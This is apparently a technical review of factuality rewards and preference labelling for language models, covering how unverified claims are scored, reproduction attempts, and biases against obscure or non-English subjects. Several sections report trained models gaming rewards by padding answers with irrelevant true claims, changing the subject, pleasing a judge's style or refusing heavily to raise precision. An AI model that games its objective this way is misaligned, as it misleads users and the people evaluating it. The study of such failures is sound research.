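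Rewarding detail made the problem worse. When Xilun Chen and colleagues added the term for the number of supported claims but not the bonus, precision and detail both rose, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. They found the model was adding general statements less relevant to the question.

Models that can see the source passages can also copy them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that rewards for supported sentences rise with every sentence a model copies instead of writing. It proposes crediting only sentences that are supported, are not copied and add something relevant to the question. The last condition would also deny credit to some empty statements, but a correct fact about immigration law could still earn it.

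### Contradiction-only: how Binary RAR works

Tong Chen and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and used GPT-4.1 to select those that call for checkable facts. They kept only prompts with at least three retrieved web pages. The search query was a reference answer, apparently the one an OpenAI model gave in the original conversation. The stored pages may therefore be more useful for finding errors on points covered in that answer than on other points in a new answer.

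During training, the model writes eight answers to a prompt. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages, each up to 512 tokens long, from the stored pages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages, then gives the answer a reward of 0 or 1.

In this version, GRPO then subtracts the mean of the eight rewards from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If two answers earn 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two good answers get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so the model moves towards the two good ones. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing about factuality from that prompt. A separate penalty, with strength β, keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

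The penalty matters because a very short answer contradicts nothing. With β at 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and tripling β prevented this. (The test probably used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, since the main 8-billion-parameter model also had β at 0.001.)

### What Binary RAR achieved

The main results are for Qwen3-8B. "Long-form error" is the average of the results for biographies and for WildHallucinations, a benchmark that includes many rare subjects. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers.

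| Training | Long-form error | Biographies alone | Short-answer error | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 76.2% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 66.9% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Online, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 51.7% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 45.8% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR had the lowest error rates and almost no loss of general quality. Its lead over the VeriScore reward on long answers comes almost entirely from biographies, since the two were nearly equal on WildHallucinations (29.2% and 29.5%).

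The comparison does not isolate the effect of how unresolved claims are treated, because Binary RAR also differs from the VeriScore reward in judging whole answers and giving no partial credit. Tong Chen and colleagues also stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit damage to general quality, while other runs typically lasted 2,000. They appear to have used VeriScore without FactGRPO's helpfulness bonus, which had made a large difference to the win rate in the other study.

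The error rates count unsupported claims as errors, although Binary RAR's reward does not. To calculate them, GPT-4.1 splits an answer into claims, and a smaller model compares each claim with ten short passages. Claims it labels "inconclusive" count as wrong, so the untrained model's 61.9% error rate can include claims that may be true. But because the evaluation and the reward use different rules, it is less likely that Binary RAR merely taught the model to satisfy the checker used in training.

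In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore dropped about 16 of its 21 unsupported claims, even though the reward doesn't penalise unresolved claims. This is probably because a model that can't predict which doubtful claims the documents will contradict does best to leave most of them out. For example, if each unsupported claim had a 5% chance of being contradicted, independently of the others, an answer with 21 unsupported claims would earn the reward 34% of the time, and an answer with five would earn it 77% of the time.

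Some of the 16 were probably true, but the published counts don't show how many.

On short questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know", which also earns full reward. After training, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which covers subjects of varying fame. The published rates imply that wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When it had to guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the knowledge. A score for long answers that counts unconfirmed claims as false does not reward admitting ignorance in this way, since an answer with no claims earns nothing.

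### The closest test of the rule itself

Tong Chen and colleagues ran one variant that changes almost nothing except how unresolved claims are treated. "Conflict-only VeriScore", the graded version of their contradiction-only rule, still checks each claim separately but raises w from 0 to 1.

The change made the reward less sensitive to failed retrieval, but the model exploited it by producing correct statements that were less relevant to the prompt, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Such padding raises the reward under this formula. For example, an answer with one refuted claim out of ten scores 0.90, and adding ten claims that aren't refuted raises its score to 0.95.

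The model trained on the ordinary VeriScore reward had behaved in much the same way, adding correct but irrelevant facts and replacing informative details with broad statements. Giving full credit to unresolved claims therefore didn't stop the padding, although it may have changed its content. With w at 0, an added claim earns credit only if the evidence supports it, whereas with w at 1 it earns full credit unless the evidence contradicts it. An invented detail that no document mentions would then earn as much credit as a supported one.

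Padding an answer with correct statements doesn't raise its score under Binary RAR. An answer with a contradiction scores 0 however many correct statements it contains, and an answer without one already has the maximum score. Tong Chen and colleagues attribute the method's success to the combination of judging the whole answer and giving no partial credit. Results from their other variants support this explanation. A version that converted VeriScore to pass or fail at a 50% threshold still reduced general quality. When another version rated whole answers from 0 to 10, the model exploited it by adopting a style that the judge scored highly.

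In preference labelling, the all-or-nothing score seems to prevent padding but leaves many pairs tied. The graded score produces fewer ties, but the model exploited it.

### Partial credit and dropping

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes an online method, FSPO, that applies the neutral rule to a model's reasoning. FSPO scores each sentence +1, 0 or −1 against Wikipedia passages and adds the average to a reward for a correct final answer. With FSPO, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at telling correct answers from false ones rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on one benchmark.

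The experiment provides little evidence about unresolved claims in particular. The zero is partly meant for phrases such as "Wait", which make no factual claim. FSPO makes supported sentences more likely and contradicted ones less likely whatever the final answer, but it adjusts neutral ones according to the response's overall score. An unresolved claim can therefore become more or less likely for reasons unrelated to its truth. The published comparisons add or remove the factuality reward but never replace the zero with another value.

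The nearest case with preference pairs is VERI-DPO, the method in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, by Weixin Liu and colleagues. They sampled eight summaries of a hospital stay for each prompt and checked every claim against the patient's records. A supported claim earns 1 point, a contradicted one costs 3 and an unresolved one costs ½. There is also a reward for including up to 12 claims and a penalty for repetition and stock phrases. Without those extras, the total can be rewritten as

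$$S - 3R - \tfrac{1}{2}U = 4\,(S + 0.625\,U) - 3N$$

VERI-DPO's factual points therefore rank summaries with the same number of claims in the same order as the general formula with w = 0.625. An unresolved claim gets slightly more credit than under the neutral rule, even though it appears to carry a penalty.

Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if the two summaries differed by at most six claims and the rejected one contained at least one likely contradiction, which left 1,513 pairs. After DPO, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when measured with the checker used to choose the pairs, and from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is more trustworthy, because the model may have learned patterns specific to the first checker. In 100 blind comparisons, two researchers in the field preferred the trained model for faithfulness 56 times and the original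 18 times.

These results show that DPO can work with partial credit for unresolved claims, but the comparisons don't isolate the ½-point penalty, so they don't establish that partial credit caused the improvement. The headline error rate also counts only contradictions, so it would not reflect a rise in unresolved claims.

No training experiment appears to have used the dropping rule, but a related measure shows how a model could exploit it. Ren and colleagues report the accuracy of their method, KnowRL, on short questions after leaving out refusals. When Amatya and colleagues tested the published model on 500 questions, this accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, much as Ren and colleagues had reported, but refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. If unresolved claims are dropped, a model could similarly raise S/(S + R) by making few claims that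 the source can settle.

### Attempts to repeat the results

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained five models with FactGRPO's reward and with Binary RAR. Qwen3-8B's average precision over five benchmarks was 60.2% without training, 60.3% with FactGRPO's reward and 62.7% with Binary RAR. Both rewards lowered precision on biographies by about a point. Almost 90% of Binary RAR's lead came from one benchmark.

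FactGRPO's reward gave higher precision on three of the five models and Binary RAR on the other two, with gaps of at most 2.4 points. The original studies reported much larger gains. Luo and colleagues ran both only as comparisons for a rival method, so they had less reason to tune them. Even so, the results give no evidence that either treatment of unresolved claims is consistently better.

Their own method also uses VeriScore but applies it more leniently. It labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable if a large enough share of its claims has support, and GPT-5 rewrites the final answer to use only reliable steps. The model then learns from these labelled steps and rewritten answers. This raised Qwen3-8B's precision to 70.8%. The best thresholds for that share were around 0.4 to 0.5, so a step could count as reliable when half its claims lacked support. A threshold of 0.6 discarded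 too much useful information.

Amatya and colleagues published their wider test in October 2026. None of the five methods they tested reproduced in full. The table includes FAITH, which adds an estimate of the model's knowledge to each prompt.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography score | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME | Helpfulness win rate | 51.2% | 37.7% |
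| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Final training reward | about −0.1 | −0.64 |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH | Average change in precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

In their FactGRPO run, Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and they adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Their result therefore doesn't refute the published gains. Some of the other runs had missing data or used substitute models.

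FLAME, the most relevant of the five to preference pairs, combines pairs ranked by general quality with pairs ranked by factual precision in its DPO stage. During this stage, the biography score fell from 49.5 to 47.9 in the published results and from 54.6 to 54.2 in the reproduction. With quality pairs alone, starting from an ordinary imitation stage, it fell by more than two points in both studies. The factuality pairs may have limited the damage from the quality pairs, but the DPO stage as a whole did not make the model more factual.

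FactAlign's failure shows another effect of count-as-false scoring when a measure also rewards detail. Under F1@K, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds half the current score. The starting model in the reproduction scored 0.43, so even a claim with a 22% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. After training, the answers were shorter but had 10.0 claims per 100 words instead of 7.7, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones. The published method also mixes in general training data, which the reproduction left out, and this omission may have contributed more to the failure than the formula did.

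### Filler claims and changes of subject

Amatya and colleagues use "filler" for claims that the evidence supports but that don't address the prompt. They found filler in 36% of the biographies from their FactGRPO model, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. All the methods that write long answers had rates between 36% and 46%, so the percentage alone doesn't show that FactGRPO taught the model to pad. The relevance judge wrongly rejected many claims, so the true percentages are probably lower.

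FactGRPO's answers to general instructions show a stronger sign of padding. The relevance filter removed 25% of its supported claims, compared with 19% to 20% for the untrained model and the three other methods that produce long answers. FactGRPO's precision was slightly higher than the untrained model's before filtering (62.4% against 61.8%) and lower afterwards (47.1% against 49.1%).

When asked about little-known people, the model sometimes wrote about something else. For Diego Suarez, a garden designer, it wrote that it had no information and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for factuality. For a humorist called Shaolin, it was asked for a biography but described the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84. For Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67.

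These examples come from Amatya and colleagues' first run, which had no bonus for helpfulness. A second run with the bonus had similar overall results, perhaps because the bonus added only about 0.03 to an average reward of 0.3. But the reward may not have created the habit of changing the subject, because the long-form scores barely changed between the end of the imitation stage and the end of online training. The imitation stage also selects answers by factual precision, so the model could have learned the habit then.

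### The experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have varied only the treatment of unresolved claims in a DPO dataset. Tian et al. ranked their DPO pairs by the share of supported claims, and Xilun Chen et al. and Tong Chen et al. later did the same. VERI-DPO gives unresolved claims partial credit but doesn't compare different amounts of credit.

A direct test would use one set of prompts, answers and three-way verdicts. The experimenter would label the pairs three times, with w at 0, ½ and 1, and train a separate model on each set of labels. Contradiction-only scoring would leave more ties, so the three training sets would need the same number of pairs, with similar prompts and answer lengths. Otherwise a difference in results might come from the amount or kind of data.

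The evaluation would have to report supported, refuted and unresolved claims separately, and people would need to look up some of the unresolved ones in better sources. A single precision score would favour the model trained with w = 0, because the score would be calculated with the same rule used to label that model's training pairs.

Each rule would also need several training runs. If changing w reverses only one pair in ten, all three models train on the same preferences for the other nine, and the difference between the models could easily be smaller than the variation between two runs on identical data. The test would be most informative on prompts where the source leaves many claims unresolved, because their pairs are the most likely to change.

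## How labels turn against obscure entities and specialist subjects

Sparse coverage of a subject doesn't necessarily bias preference labels, because each pair compares two answers to the same prompt. If the source confirms every true claim with the same probability, it lowers both scores by the same proportion. Suppose 90% of one answer's claims are true and 83% of the other's. Under count-as-false scoring, a source that confirms half of all true claims gives them average scores of 0.45 and 0.42, so the more accurate answer still scores higher.

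For any single pair, though, low coverage makes the label depend more on luck. For example, a detailed answer might have 18 true claims out of 20 and a cautious one five out of six. If the source confirms each true claim independently with a probability of 90%, the detailed answer wins 67% of the time. At 20%, it wins only 54% of the time. Random mistakes like these weaken the training signal without pushing the model consistently in one direction. The labels become biased when coverage differs between kinds of claims, when one pass mark applies to every subject, or when a filter removes some subjects from the data.

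### Specific claims lose support first

Any source that mentions Elin Torvald, an invented example, will confirm that she was a Norwegian botanist, but only a local newspaper confirms where she taught. Suppose the detailed answer makes five general claims, all true, and 15 specific claims, of which 13 are true. The cautious answer makes five true general claims and one false specific claim. The table shows their average scores under count-as-false scoring, assuming the checker never accepts a false claim.

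| Coverage of general claims | Coverage of specific claims | Detailed answer | Cautious answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.83 | detailed |
| 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.75 | detailed |
| 20% | 20% | 0.18 | 0.17 | detailed |
| 80% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.67 | cautious |

The label reverses in the last row, so DPO would make the model more likely to write answers like the cautious one, which has a smaller share of true claims and 13 fewer true facts.

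A much smaller difference in coverage is enough to cause this. If the source confirms 80% of general claims, the cautious answer wins on average when the source confirms fewer than 72% of the specific ones. The threshold is this high because the two answers are close in accuracy. If the detailed answer were far more accurate, it would still win with a larger difference in coverage.

Giving unresolved claims half credit still leaves the cautious answer ahead in this example. If the source also refutes one in five of the false claims, the detailed answer scores 0.66 and the cautious one 0.82. Dropping the unresolved claims still leaves the cautious answer slightly ahead, at 0.95 against 0.94. The detailed answer scores higher only if each unresolved claim gets more than 0.96 of a point, as it does under contradiction-only scoring. The right credit is the share of unresolved claims that are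 true, which is 0.88 for the detailed answer and 0.56 for the cautious one, so no single value is right for both.

The audit by Amatya and colleagues includes a real answer with this pattern. A model trained with FactAlign wrote about Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, and VeriScore accepted the claims that she was a community leader and an activist, counting "community leader" twice because the extractor had produced two nearly identical versions. It rejected the claim that she was active in the civil rights movement in Mississippi. That claim may well be false, but an answer that stopped at "community leader and activist" would have scored higher even if it were true.

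Xilun Chen and colleagues would have excluded the invented pair, because they paired only answers of similar length. Factual answers tend to be shorter, and the researchers wanted to keep DPO from training the model to write much shorter answers. Matching length doesn't help when the rival answer is just as long but makes only general statements. Amatya and colleagues' FactGRPO model, for example, described Japanese art instead of the artist Kubota Beisen and scored 0.74 for factuality.

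### One pass mark for every subject

FactAlign trains with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, so it doesn't compare answers to the same prompt. Huang and Chen labelled an answer good if its F1@100 was above 0.75, whatever the prompt.

For an answer with exactly 100 claims, F1@100 is the number of supported claims divided by 100. Suppose Wikipedia confirms 70% of the true claims about an obscure subject and 90% of those about a famous one. An entirely true answer about the obscure subject scores 0.70 and counts as bad. If an answer about the famous subject has 15 false claims, Wikipedia confirms 76 or 77 of the other 85, so the answer counts as good.

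An absolute cut-off can mark every answer about a subject as bad, and KTO then makes all of those answers less likely without identifying a better one. Comparing answers within each prompt, as Tian and colleagues and Lin and colleagues did, avoids this, though it can still reverse individual pairs.

FactAlign's sentence labels are stricter still, because a sentence counts as good only if every claim in it has support. If a sentence makes three true claims and the source has an independent 90% chance of confirming each one, the sentence counts as good 73% of the time. If the chance is 50%, that falls to 12.5%. Training therefore most discourages sentences that combine several details about an obscure subject.

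Huang and Chen had GPT-4-Turbo write their prompts and told it to choose objects that were "very specific and niche" within 38 broad topics, which makes uneven coverage likely. They tried cut-offs of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, and 0.75 gave the best results and roughly equal numbers of good and bad answers. Because that balance is across the whole dataset, answers could still be labelled mostly good on well-documented topics and mostly bad elsewhere.

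### Filters that remove obscure prompts

Many labellers discard prompts that the source covers poorly. This prevents some wrong labels, but it also changes which topics the model learns about.

The simplest filter keeps only subjects with a Wikipedia article. How much it removes depends on the type of subject. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* when they built a test set of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They started with the entries in Wikidata, a database run by Wikipedia's parent organisation, and counted how many had an English Wikipedia article. They then removed stubs, articles that Wikipedia's editors have marked as too short and incomplete.

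| | Wikidata entries | With an English article | With an article that isn't a stub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 426,449 | 10% | 4% |
| Natural disasters | 6,948 | 53% | 49% |
| Car models | 12,917 | 57% | 50% |

The figure for rivers overstates the practical loss. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that many of the river entries come from mass imports of other databases, and users may never ask about most of them. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from a million real conversations with chatbots, is a better guide to what users ask. Of the 7,917 named entities it takes from the English conversations, 52% had no Wikipedia page. Its examples include a podcast about dentistry, a driving school and a piece of software for reading joysticks. A labeller who required a Wikipedia article would leave out about half of the benchmark's entities.

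Filters on the amount of evidence work in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues removed entities for which they found no usable web pages. Binary RAR required at least three retrieved pages per prompt. Braslavski and colleagues removed stubs and articles of fewer than 200 characters, and they acknowledge that this tilts their set towards popular subjects. Even the "obscure" rivers in their test are among the better-documented 4%.

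A model trained on the remaining pairs gets no direct factuality signal about the removed subjects, but training may still change how it writes about them. On well-documented subjects, a detailed answer can win because the source confirms the details, so the model may learn to give more detail. If it does the same on subjects it has learned little about, it will invent more. Reversed pairs carry the opposite risk, because they teach a model to leave out details it could have stated correctly.

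Requiring a minimum difference in score between two answers removes obscure prompts less visibly. Lower coverage reduces both scores, and the difference between them shrinks in proportion. If 90% of one answer's claims are true and 75% of the other's, the average difference is 0.135 at 90% coverage and 0.075 at 50%. Xilun Chen and colleagues required a difference of more than 0.1, so a pair with the average difference would pass at 90% coverage and fail at 50%.

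Some of the poorly covered pairs get through by chance. The next table assumes that each answer has 20 claims, with 18 true in one and 15 in the other, and that the source confirms each true claim independently.

| Coverage | Pairs that pass the filter | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 20% | 29% | 30% |

The filter removes more pairs as coverage falls, but the labels on the remaining pairs also get worse. At 20% coverage, a difference of more than 0.1 often means only that the search happened to confirm more of one answer's claims. Xilun Chen and colleagues also kept the pair with the widest difference for each question, which tends to select differences inflated by chance. The filter removed under a tenth of their 4,000 questions, perhaps because those questions resembled ordinary user requests and web search covered most of them. It would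 probably remove a larger share of prompts about little-known people.

### Few refutations on obscure subjects

To judge how much damage these mechanisms do, a labeller needs to know whether unresolved claims about obscure subjects are mostly true. The largest body of evidence comes from LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that Saeed and Razniewski had gpt-5-mini write from memory. It began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the links in each article supplied the subjects for the next ones. The number of links separating a subject from Bush therefore roughly measures its obscurity.

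Wikipedia had articles on 56.7% of a random sample of 1,000 subjects. Saeed and Razniewski also took separate samples at each distance from Bush. The last three columns give the average verdicts on subjects with a Wikipedia article.

| Links from Bush | Subjects sampled | In Wikipedia | Supported | Unresolved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 94.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 92% | 84.6% | 14.4% | 1.1% |
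| 3 | 200 | 84% | 80.3% | 19.1% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 200 | 67% | 72.6% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 200 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 29.8% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 200 | 51% | 56.0% | 43.0% | 1.0% |

The first row covers only ten articles, so the second is a better baseline. Support still falls by almost 29 points from there. Missing articles can't explain this fall, because the percentages exclude subjects without an article. Counting those subjects as entirely unsupported would lower the figure at six links from 56% to about 29%.

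Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't make more false claims about obscure subjects and that the sources don't cover its knowledge of them. The figures don't establish this, because a source that doesn't mention something can't refute a claim about it. At six links, 1% of claims are refuted and 43% are unresolved, so even if every verdict is correct, the share of false claims could be anywhere from 1% to 44%.

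Refutations are also rare because the judge's instructions allow a "refuted" verdict only when the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim. If a "refuted" verdict came with an explanation such as "the evidence does not mention this", the software changed it to unresolved. This is a sensible way to separate omission from contradiction, but it leaves most invented claims unresolved.

The estimated share of false claims therefore depends heavily on how often Wikipedia refutes them. In a preliminary test with the same model on 500 articles, 4.5% of claims were refuted and 6.0% were unresolved. At most 10.5% of the claims were therefore false, so Wikipedia refuted at least 43% of the false ones. If it refuted the same share at six links, only about 2% of claims at that distance would be false. If the shorter articles refuted only one false claim in 40, 40% would be false.

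Some of the published figures suggest that errors do increase with obscurity. Wikipedia confirms far fewer claims at six links than at two, and presumably refutes a smaller share of the false ones too. Yet the refuted share of all claims stays roughly flat, so there are probably more false claims at six links. Among settled claims (those confirmed or refuted), the refuted share grows from 1.3% to 3.5%. This is weak evidence, because the sample at six links contained only about ten refuted claims.

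Saeed and Razniewski had three models write encyclopedias, then checked 1,000 subjects that all three had covered against the same Wikipedia articles. The articles supported 88.6% of gpt-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of a DeepSeek model's and 79.1% of Llama-3.3-70B's. The published precision figures imply that roughly 10% of gpt-5-mini's claims were unresolved and 1% refuted, against 17% and 4% for Llama. If unresolved claims reflected only gaps in Wikipedia, the models should have had similar shares of them. Llama may have included less well-known details, but it probably also invented more, since a higher share of its claims was refuted.

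Some unresolved claims are true. In a later paper about the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski show the verdicts on an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and left six unresolved, and curated websites then supported five of those six. But one article about a well-documented conference is weak evidence about the other unresolved claims. On subjects missing from Wikipedia, curated websites still left 41.8% of claims unresolved, and 28% of those subjects had no usable web evidence.

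The later paper is also more cautious in places. It says that the evidence can't distinguish little-known facts from plausible inventions, and that some of the encyclopedia's subjects may not exist. Invented subjects are especially bad for preference pairs, because no source will contradict either answer's claims about them.

### More errors without Wikipedia pages

WildHallucinations suggests the opposite. Zhao and colleagues asked 15 models for a paragraph about each of their entities and checked the claims against the web pages they had collected. Their stricter measure gives an answer one point if the evidence supports every claim in it and zero otherwise. They compared eight models' scores on entities with and without Wikipedia pages, and all eight scored lower on those without. They concluded that models hallucinate more about such entities.

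Their score counts unresolved claims as false, so a shortage of evidence would produce the same result. The strict measure also magnifies small differences in coverage. GPT-4o's answers averaged about 27 claims. If each claim independently has a 4% chance of going unsupported, a third of such answers get full marks, but at 6%, fewer than a fifth do. A two-point gap in coverage could therefore nearly halve the score of a model that was equally truthful about both kinds of entity.

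Zhao and colleagues checked some of the unsupported claims by hand, for three models and 50 entities. They judged that 19% to 27% of these claims, depending on the model, were not real mistakes, because either the search had missed the supporting text or the judge had misread it. This suggests that most of the rest were errors, but the check looked only for claims that some collected page supported, so a true claim missing from all the pages would apparently have counted as a mistake. The published rates also combine entities with and without Wikipedia pages, so they don't show whether the checker was less reliable for entities without one.

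Two of the models that scored lower, Command R and Command R+, search the web before they answer. Because they have less need to rely on poor memory, a shortage of evidence is a more plausible part of the explanation. But they may also have found fewer good pages to write from. When Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported claims from these two models, they attributed 44% to the model departing from text it had retrieved, 28% to mistakes by the checker, and 18% to contradictions on the web. For example, one page listed the researcher Dongmei Zhang as a deputy managing director, while another listed her as an assistant managing director.

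LLMpedia and WildHallucinations therefore agree that evidence becomes scarcer for obscure subjects, but neither establishes what share of the unconfirmed claims is true.

### Popularity and real errors

RiDiC helps separate the two explanations because it includes a fact the researchers could check without searching for it. Braslavski and colleagues divided the subjects of each type into three tiers by how many views their English Wikipedia pages received in 2024, with each tier accounting for a third of the views. Because a few subjects attract most of the views, the top tier for rivers contains only 81, or 0.2% of those with a page.

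Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 each described every subject, and their answers were scored with a modified FActScore. The table gives factual precision in English for Llama and GPT-5. Qwen's scores were close to Llama's. The last column shows scores for the least popular tier when results from Wikipedia's own search engine are added to the evidence.

| Subject | Model | Most popular | Middle | Least popular | Least popular, more evidence |
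|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | Llama | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Rivers | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Disasters | Llama | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Disasters | GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Cars | Llama | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Cars | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Precision is lower for less popular subjects, across every model and type of subject. Extra pages recover only a small part of the loss for Llama, and for GPT-5 they help only on rivers. They can still help with individual claims. In GPT-5's description of Hurricane Debby, the checker could confirm heavy rain in Puerto Rico from the storm's own article, but it needed search results to confirm heavy rain in the Dominican Republic and flash flooding in the Lesser Antilles. No source confirmed that Debby dissipated without causing severe destruction.

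For the most popular subjects, the additional evidence lowered GPT-5's precision by 8 to 12 points. A page that supports a claim still supports it when other pages are available, so much of this drop probably comes from the checker, which passes only the five best-matching paragraphs to the judge. A weaker page can displace the useful one. Some of the claims that lost support may also have been wrongly judged as supported before.

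In the check that doesn't depend on finding the right passage, Braslavski and colleagues extracted a river's length from each answer and compared it with the figure in Wikidata. Every river in the test has a Wikidata figure, so missing evidence can't make a correct length look wrong. Llama's average relative error rose from 7% for the most popular rivers to 63% for the least popular, and Qwen's rose from 3% to 80%. GPT-5's was 10% for the most popular rivers, 4% for the middle tier and 17% for the least popular.

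Wikidata also has mistakes. It gave the Chicago River's length as 1.6 miles when Wikipedia had 156. One mistake of that size would add about 20 points to the average relative error for the least popular rivers. But all three models also made larger absolute errors on obscure rivers, even though those rivers are generally shorter. Mistakes in Wikidata also don't explain why Llama and Qwen did so much worse than GPT-5 on largely the same kind of rivers.

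So small models do make more errors about obscure rivers, and this accounts for part of the decline in precision. But river length is one very specific kind of fact, so the result doesn't show what share of other unconfirmed claims are false. The increase in errors is much smaller for GPT-5, which suggests that how much credit an unresolved claim should get depends on which model wrote it.

Obscure subjects also share names more often, so a search is more likely to return evidence about the wrong one. Without the explanations Wikipedia adds in brackets, 3,293 river names in the set are ambiguous, and English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers. Zhao and colleagues removed names with several meanings before they began, so their results leave out much of this problem.

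### Language and region

A subject can be obscure in one language and familiar in another. Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between English and Chinese page views for natural disasters, compared with about 0.6 for rivers and cars. A labeller who uses English page views to identify obscure disasters will therefore misclassify many that Chinese readers know well.

The Chinese results were much lower. GPT-5's precision fell from 0.55 in English to 0.38 in Chinese for rivers, from 0.66 to 0.40 for disasters, and from 0.67 to 0.42 for cars. The Chinese prompts covered only subjects with a Chinese Wikipedia page, which should have made them easier. Models may know less in Chinese, but Chinese Wikipedia also has less information to check claims against. Only 2,984 of the 11,204 rivers in the set with a Chinese page had one that wasn't a stub.

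The checker adds errors too. Braslavski and colleagues translated the claims and evidence from FActScore's human-labelled data into Chinese, and their checker gave a precision of 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from the human labels. The gap of about eight points doesn't explain the whole difference between the languages, but the translated evidence was as full as the English original, so the test leaves out the effect of thin Chinese articles. When they added search results, GPT-5's precision on rivers fell from 0.38 to 0.20, and they suspect that the search ranked misleading passages too highly.

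Differences between regions were less consistent. In English, GPT-5's precision was 0.62 for rivers in the Americas, 0.55 for Africa and 0.45 for Europe. For disasters, precision was highest for Africa, at 0.78, but this covers only 18 events. Braslavski and colleagues found no clear bias between continents. They suggest that differences may be greater between countries, and cite earlier work in which models wrote more accurately about people from Western countries.

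LLMpedia shows a clearer difference between two historical topics. Wikipedia had articles on 83.0% of the subjects that the DeepSeek model covered in the US civil rights movement and 70.3% of those in Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. On the subjects with articles, 17.4% of the model's claims about the civil rights movement were unresolved, compared with 24.8% of those about Dutch colonisation. Wikipedia refuted 2.3% of these claims on each topic. Counting unresolved claims as false therefore makes the model look less reliable on colonial history, although Wikipedia contradicts it no more often.

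Comparing answers within a prompt cancels such differences if they affect both answers equally. A fixed cut-off for all prompts doesn't cancel them, so it would label more answers about Southeast Asia as bad. None of these studies reports coverage separately for general and specific claims, so we don't know how often a language or region reverses the order of a pair.

### A legal dataset

In specialist fields, labels can depend heavily on whether the search found the right document. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes preference pairs for 100 legal questions, each with six versions of the retrieved text. If the text can answer the question, an attempted answer ranks above a refusal, and attempted answers are then ranked by whether the text supports them, whether they are correct and whether they are complete. If the text can't answer the question,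 a refusal ranks above any attempted answer.

In the question about appealing against a federal agency, the general limit is 30 days, but a separate paragraph allows 60. If the search misses that paragraph and the labeller recognises that the remaining text can't settle the question, an answer that correctly gives 60 days loses to a refusal. The same answer beats the refusal if another version of the search finds the paragraph. When the paragraph is missing, an answer of 30 days ties with an answer of 60, because the rule doesn't consider whether attempted answers are correct.

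These labels make sense for a legal assistant that must answer only from the documents it receives. Using them to train a model that answers from memory would teach it to refuse questions on which the search had failed, even if it could answer them correctly. The rule also discards the 2,380 of 3,600 comparisons that were ties, leaving 1,220 preferences. If ties are more common in areas of law that the search covers poorly, those areas will contribute less to the training.

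A specialist subject doesn't cause trouble when the source contains nearly everything an answer should say. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* uses the patient's record both as the material for hospital summaries and as the source for checking their claims. A detail missing from the record usually doesn't belong in the summary. After DPO, the summaries contained 4.1 more supported claims on average and were 304 characters longer, so the model had not learned to avoid specific details. The reward for including more claims probably helped, but the checker could also confirm specific details as readily as general ones.

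## Checking a labelled set and repairing it

Labellers can find many unreliable pairs before a model is trained on them if they have saved each answer's claims, the three-way verdicts and the evidence. The six-step audit below uses an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs to show what each step finds and how many pairs about obscure subjects are lost.

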